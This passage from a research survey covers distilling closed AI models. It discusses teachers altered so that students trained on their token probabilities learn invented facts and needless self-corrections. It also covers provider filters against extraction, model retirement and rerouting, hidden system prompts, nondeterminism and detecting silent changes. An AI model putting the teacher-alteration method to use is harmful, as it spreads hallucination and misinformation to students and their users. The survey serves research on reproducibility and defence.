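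Zhan and colleagues examined questions that the students answered correctly before distillation but wrongly afterwards. Some students fluently stated invented facts. Others reached the right answer, started to check it unnecessarily and changed to a wrong one, or got stuck repeating a phrase. In the cases of needless checking, the teacher kept the right answer 89–95% of the time when it continued from the same partial solution. Distillation therefore caused an error that the teacher usually didn't make. Comparing the two models' wrong answers would miss this error, but a control student trained on another teacher's text should reveal it.

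In a second experiment, the team altered the teachers using only mathematics problems. The Gemma teacher kept its accuracy on other subjects fairly well, but the Qwen teacher's score fell from 65.5% to 48.2% on the knowledge test and from 32.1% to 19.5% on graduate-level questions. A provider that used the method carelessly could therefore harm its paying customers as well as distillers.

It is also unclear why the students failed so badly. When the team altered the teacher, the average token-level difference between the Qwen student and its teacher hardly changed. But the distillation loss more often favoured one of the student's wrong solutions over a right one. The share of mathematics prompts where this happened rose from 36.3% to 46.3% for Qwen and from 22.8% to 38.5% for Gemma. This suggests that the students received misleading feedback on their own attempts.

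The failed students learned by on-policy distillation using the teacher's token probabilities, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide. The results therefore don't show that students trained on text alone would collapse in the same way. They might well be harder to train, since Ishmam and Marino found that students learned more from corrections in their own style than from the teacher's. The teachers in the experiment had at most 12 billion weights, and there is no evidence here that any commercial provider uses the method. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse it to spread hallucination and misinformation.

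### Costs to ordinary users and researchers

The restrictions affect many people who never train a model. Programs that shorten a long conversation, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through may need rewriting to work with Anthropic's new rules. Customers who instead drop the affected reasoning can pay for many more output tokens. O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning they can't read, and that this reasoning often gives the first sign that an automated agent is going wrong.

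Filters also block some legitimate requests. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1%, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), but a customer may still have to pay for a blocked request. Builders and researchers could be wrongly blocked much more often, because their prompts look more like distillation than the average customer's do. If the filter mostly blocks one kind of prompt, it leaves a gap in the training data, and the student may fail on that kind of question even though its teacher could have answered it.

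Research into inherited faults looks especially suspicious to providers. Semafor reports that OpenAI watches for users who score its models' answers, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts on a narrow subject. A researcher who asks a closed teacher model 1,000 similar questions, 400 times each, and scores the answers against an answer key would match several of these signs.

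## Why results that depend on a closed teacher are hard to reproduce

Researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment with a closed teacher even if the provider never blocks them. The provider can put a new model behind an old name, change the instructions it adds to each prompt, or shut the model down. Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt.

### A new model under an old name

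*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers concluded that GPT-4 had got worse. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied that all 500 numbers in the test were prime (*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, AI as Normal Technology). When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost an ability.

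A later version of the study, *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, included composite numbers and still found that accuracy fell, from 84% to 51%. A model that always guessed "prime" would score 50% on an even mix of primes and composites, so the March version may have had some ability to tell them apart. The choice of composites could explain why Kapoor and Narayanan's results differed, because they left out numbers with small factors, which are the easiest to recognise as composite.

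A change in the teacher's behaviour matters for distillation even if its ability stays the same. A student trained on the March answers to Kapoor and Narayanan's questions would learn to guess "prime", and one trained on the June answers would learn to guess "composite".

OpenAI offered the two versions under separate dated names, so a researcher could choose between them. With an undated name, the provider can switch the model without warning. Google switched "gemini-flash-latest" to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Anyone who collected training text under that name from April to June got it from two different teachers.

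Even a version number may not guarantee that researchers reach the same model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October it was sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have also gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December. Anyone who repeats the Salesforce test of stated confidence under the old name will now measure a different model. On its separate cloud platform, Google typically returns an error for a retired model, which is less convenient but much safer for research.

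### Retirement dates

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, with exceptions for safety or compliance. The table gives some current dates from their schedules and from Google's release notes:

| Model | Notice given | End date | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|---|
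| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | Error |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | Error |
| GPT-5 and o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | Refused |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | Refused |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash answers |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon answers |

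A closed teacher can easily become unavailable before a paper that used it comes out. OpenAI gave only three months' notice before retiring GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half its stated minimum. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, and the name will have referred to that model for only nine weeks.

Access can also end earlier for new users. In September, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them, so a group that had never done so could no longer use them to check someone else's results.

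Retirement also affects models used as judges. GPT-4o graded the main results for both GAD and SODA, so after 14 January nobody will be able to score a new method with the same judge through OpenAI's standard service. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new training jobs on 6 January 2027, after which outsiders who want to repeat Cloud and colleagues' owl experiment will have to use other models.

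### Hidden instructions and routing

A service can change its answers without changing the model's weights. Many services put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of Grok on the social network X. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

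In the owl experiment, a system prompt was enough to give the teacher a preference that passed to its student through plain numbers. A provider's hidden prompt might therefore affect a student without anyone noticing it in the training text, though the experiment's teacher and student had the same starting weights.

Different models may also answer requests that name the same model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Claude Fable 5's benchmark scores are for a deployed system "with fallbacks", which presumably means that another model handles some requests. Gateways such as OpenRouter add more variation by forwarding requests to whichever companies serve the model. Routing faults can also go unnoticed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's account of infrastructure bugs in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers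 for weeks and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak.

### Different answers at temperature 0

At temperature 0, a model always picks its most probable token, so the same prompt should always get the same answer. In practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum:

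(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects how it splits up the sums. One user's results therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

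Thinking Machines Lab had the open model Qwen3-235B answer one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. After the team made the order of additions independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical. Long reasoning makes the problem worse. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and change the accuracy.

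For a recent measurement across many models, Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, asked 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, five times each at temperature 0. Each problem came in four versions. The measure of consistency was:

consistency = (5 − number of times the final answer changed) / 5

The average was between 0.86 and 0.88, depending on the version. An average of 0.87 means about 0.65 changes in each set of five answers. Rounding probably doesn't explain all of these changes, because Akimitsu sent the requests through OpenRouter, and OpenAI's reasoning models silently ignored the temperature setting.

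Builders often can't choose the temperature of the newest closed teachers. Anthropic removed the setting from the October 2026 version of its interface, and its recent models already rejected any value except the default. Google deprecated the setting in July. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 doesn't offer it either. Without this setting, a builder can't use temperature 0 to get more repeatable answers or raise the temperature to correct for overconfidence.

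Averages are easier to reproduce than individual answers. In the same study, GPT-5 had a success rate close to 96% in each of three runs, but the number of valid test cases it wrote varied for 10 of the 43 requirements. Someone who repeats a distillation experiment will therefore train on different text even if the teacher's average accuracy is the same. The students will also differ for reasons unrelated to the teacher, as Cui and Pei found.

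### Detecting a change

A teacher's answers vary even when the teacher hasn't changed, so a researcher needs to know how much variation to expect before concluding that it has. If each of 1,000 answers has a 20% chance of being wrong, a collection has 200 wrong answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 13. The difference between two such collections has a standard deviation of about 18. If the first collection has 200 wrong answers, a second with 210 is no evidence of a change, but one with 260 is strong evidence.

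Token probabilities can reveal much smaller changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for over four months and compared the average log probabilities of the first token. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models that companies served to customers. The others included suspected changes to Grok 4 and to the copy of GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service. They found none in the 19 models served by OpenAI itself, which is some evidence that a closed model can stay stable under one name. But the method can't identify what changed, and only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

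The team's 2026 method needs only the model's text output. It looks for prompts where two first words are almost equally likely, so that at temperature 0 the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A small change to the weights makes one word more likely, and the model then gives that word every time. If both words are equally likely, three answers to one prompt will all match by chance 25% of the time. With five such prompts, this will happen on all five only about 0.1% of the time.

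Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues monitored 53 hosted models this way for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, a hosting company, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. Most of the services were cheap, so these results are weak evidence about the leading closed models. The method also needs a temperature at or near zero and a visible first word, so builders can't use it as designed on closed models whose temperature is fixed or whose reasoning is hidden.

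A builder can still send a fixed set of questions to the teacher at the start, middle and end of data collection. This check is less sensitive, but it can detect a change large enough to matter for those questions.

### What survives a teacher's retirement

Researchers can keep testing the student as long as they have its weights. If they also saved the teacher's answers, they can retrain the student, train a larger one, correct examples they suspect are wrong, or compare the student with a control. Kaplan and colleagues trained a Qwen model on Alpaca's answers in 2026, three years after the Alpaca team collected them from text-davinci-003. Without a saved copy, they would have had to generate new answers with a different teacher, which would have been a different experiment.

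Once a closed teacher is no longer available, researchers can't ask it new questions to find out whether a gap in the prompts caused a mistake, or take more samples to measure how often the teacher made it. Suppose they saved ten answers to a question and two are wrong. The estimated error rate is 20%, but its standard error is about 13 percentage points, and they can't reduce it without more samples. If they saved only one answer and it is wrong, they can't tell whether the mistake is rare or common.

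Access to a retired model may sometimes be restored, but research groups can't plan on it. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights over the long term and hopes to make past models available again, though it gives no date. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown.

### What a paper should record

A few papers take some of the right precautions. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning with language models, ran the methods it compared on the same day, so that a change in the service would be less likely to favour one. It also fixed the model version where the provider allowed it, took three independent samples and repeated the work with an open-weight model.

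For black-box distillation, a useful record would include at least the following:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model name, provider, any gateway, and dates of the first and last requests | Shows whether the name switched models during collection |
| All settings, including any that the service refused or ignored | Prevents a false claim that the answers came from temperature 0 |
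| Full prompts, including system prompts and any reference material | Allows the same test with another teacher |
| Every raw answer, with its time and the model name the service returned | Allows retraining and a search for the original mistake |
| Filter rules and the rejected answers | Allows others to measure what the filter removed |
| Results from several training runs | Separates the teacher's effect from chance |

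Builders are probably most likely to throw away the rejected answers. Filtering can make the teacher's preferred answers more common, so someone with only the filtered data could overestimate how strongly the teacher preferred them.

### When the answers can't be published

Researchers who save a closed model's answers may still be unable to publish them. A public dataset makes the text available to people who never accepted the provider's ban on training competing models. Even if Sokhansanj is right that copyright doesn't protect the outputs, the researcher who collected them still has a contract with the provider. The prompts can also prevent release, for example when they contain users' personal details or come from a question set whose licence forbids copying.

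Researchers can often release something short of the full text. Akimitsu published the grading rules, code and full results but kept the 60 problems private so that future models wouldn't train on them. It offers the problems to researchers who agree to the same restriction. A distillation team could share the teacher's answers on request, if its contract allows. It could also list which questions the teacher and student missed and which wrong option each chose. That list would be enough to check a claim that the two models make identical errors on a multiple-choice test.

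### Open teachers as an alternative

An open-weight teacher avoids most of these problems. The OpenThoughts project, for example, collected solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and later from QwQ-32B, both open models, and published the questions and answers. As with Alpaca, anyone can retrain a student on that data, but here they can also download the same teacher, give it new questions and measure its token probabilities.

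Researchers need to run the teacher on their own machines to get this benefit, since most of the suspected changes in the 2025 monitoring study affected open models that other companies hosted. Even then, the teacher's answers will vary between runs by default. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that makes them repeatable, even at temperatures above 0, but runs about 34% slower on average.

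Model licences vary in what they allow. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists DeepSeek's models under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, modify and redistribute them. Meta's Llama 4 licence requires "Llama" in the names of derived models, and large hosting businesses need a separate agreement to offer Kimi K3. Courts have not tested many of these conditions.

The main drawback of using an open teacher instead is that it is less capable. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a common index on 3 December. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. In September, Mozilla estimated an average lag of about four months, with larger gaps in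 expert knowledge work and in finding details in very long texts. It also found that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score on the index it used, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below.

A small student may lose less by learning from an open teacher than these gaps suggest. Students of an open teacher did about as well as students of a closed one in *Probing to Refine*, and better in the study of legal summaries. A team that needs a closed teacher's extra ability can still repeat part of its experiment with an open one to check whether the main finding depends on the closed model.

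Researchers also can't trace an open-weight teacher's mistakes to their source without its training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided all the training data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI. If DeepSeek-R1 makes a mistake, researchers can measure how it passes to a student but can't search R1's training data for its origin. They can search the training data of a fully open model such as Olmo 3, for which Lambert lists the weights, data and code as public. Olmo 3 dates from November 2025, so using it as the teacher probably means giving up more capability.
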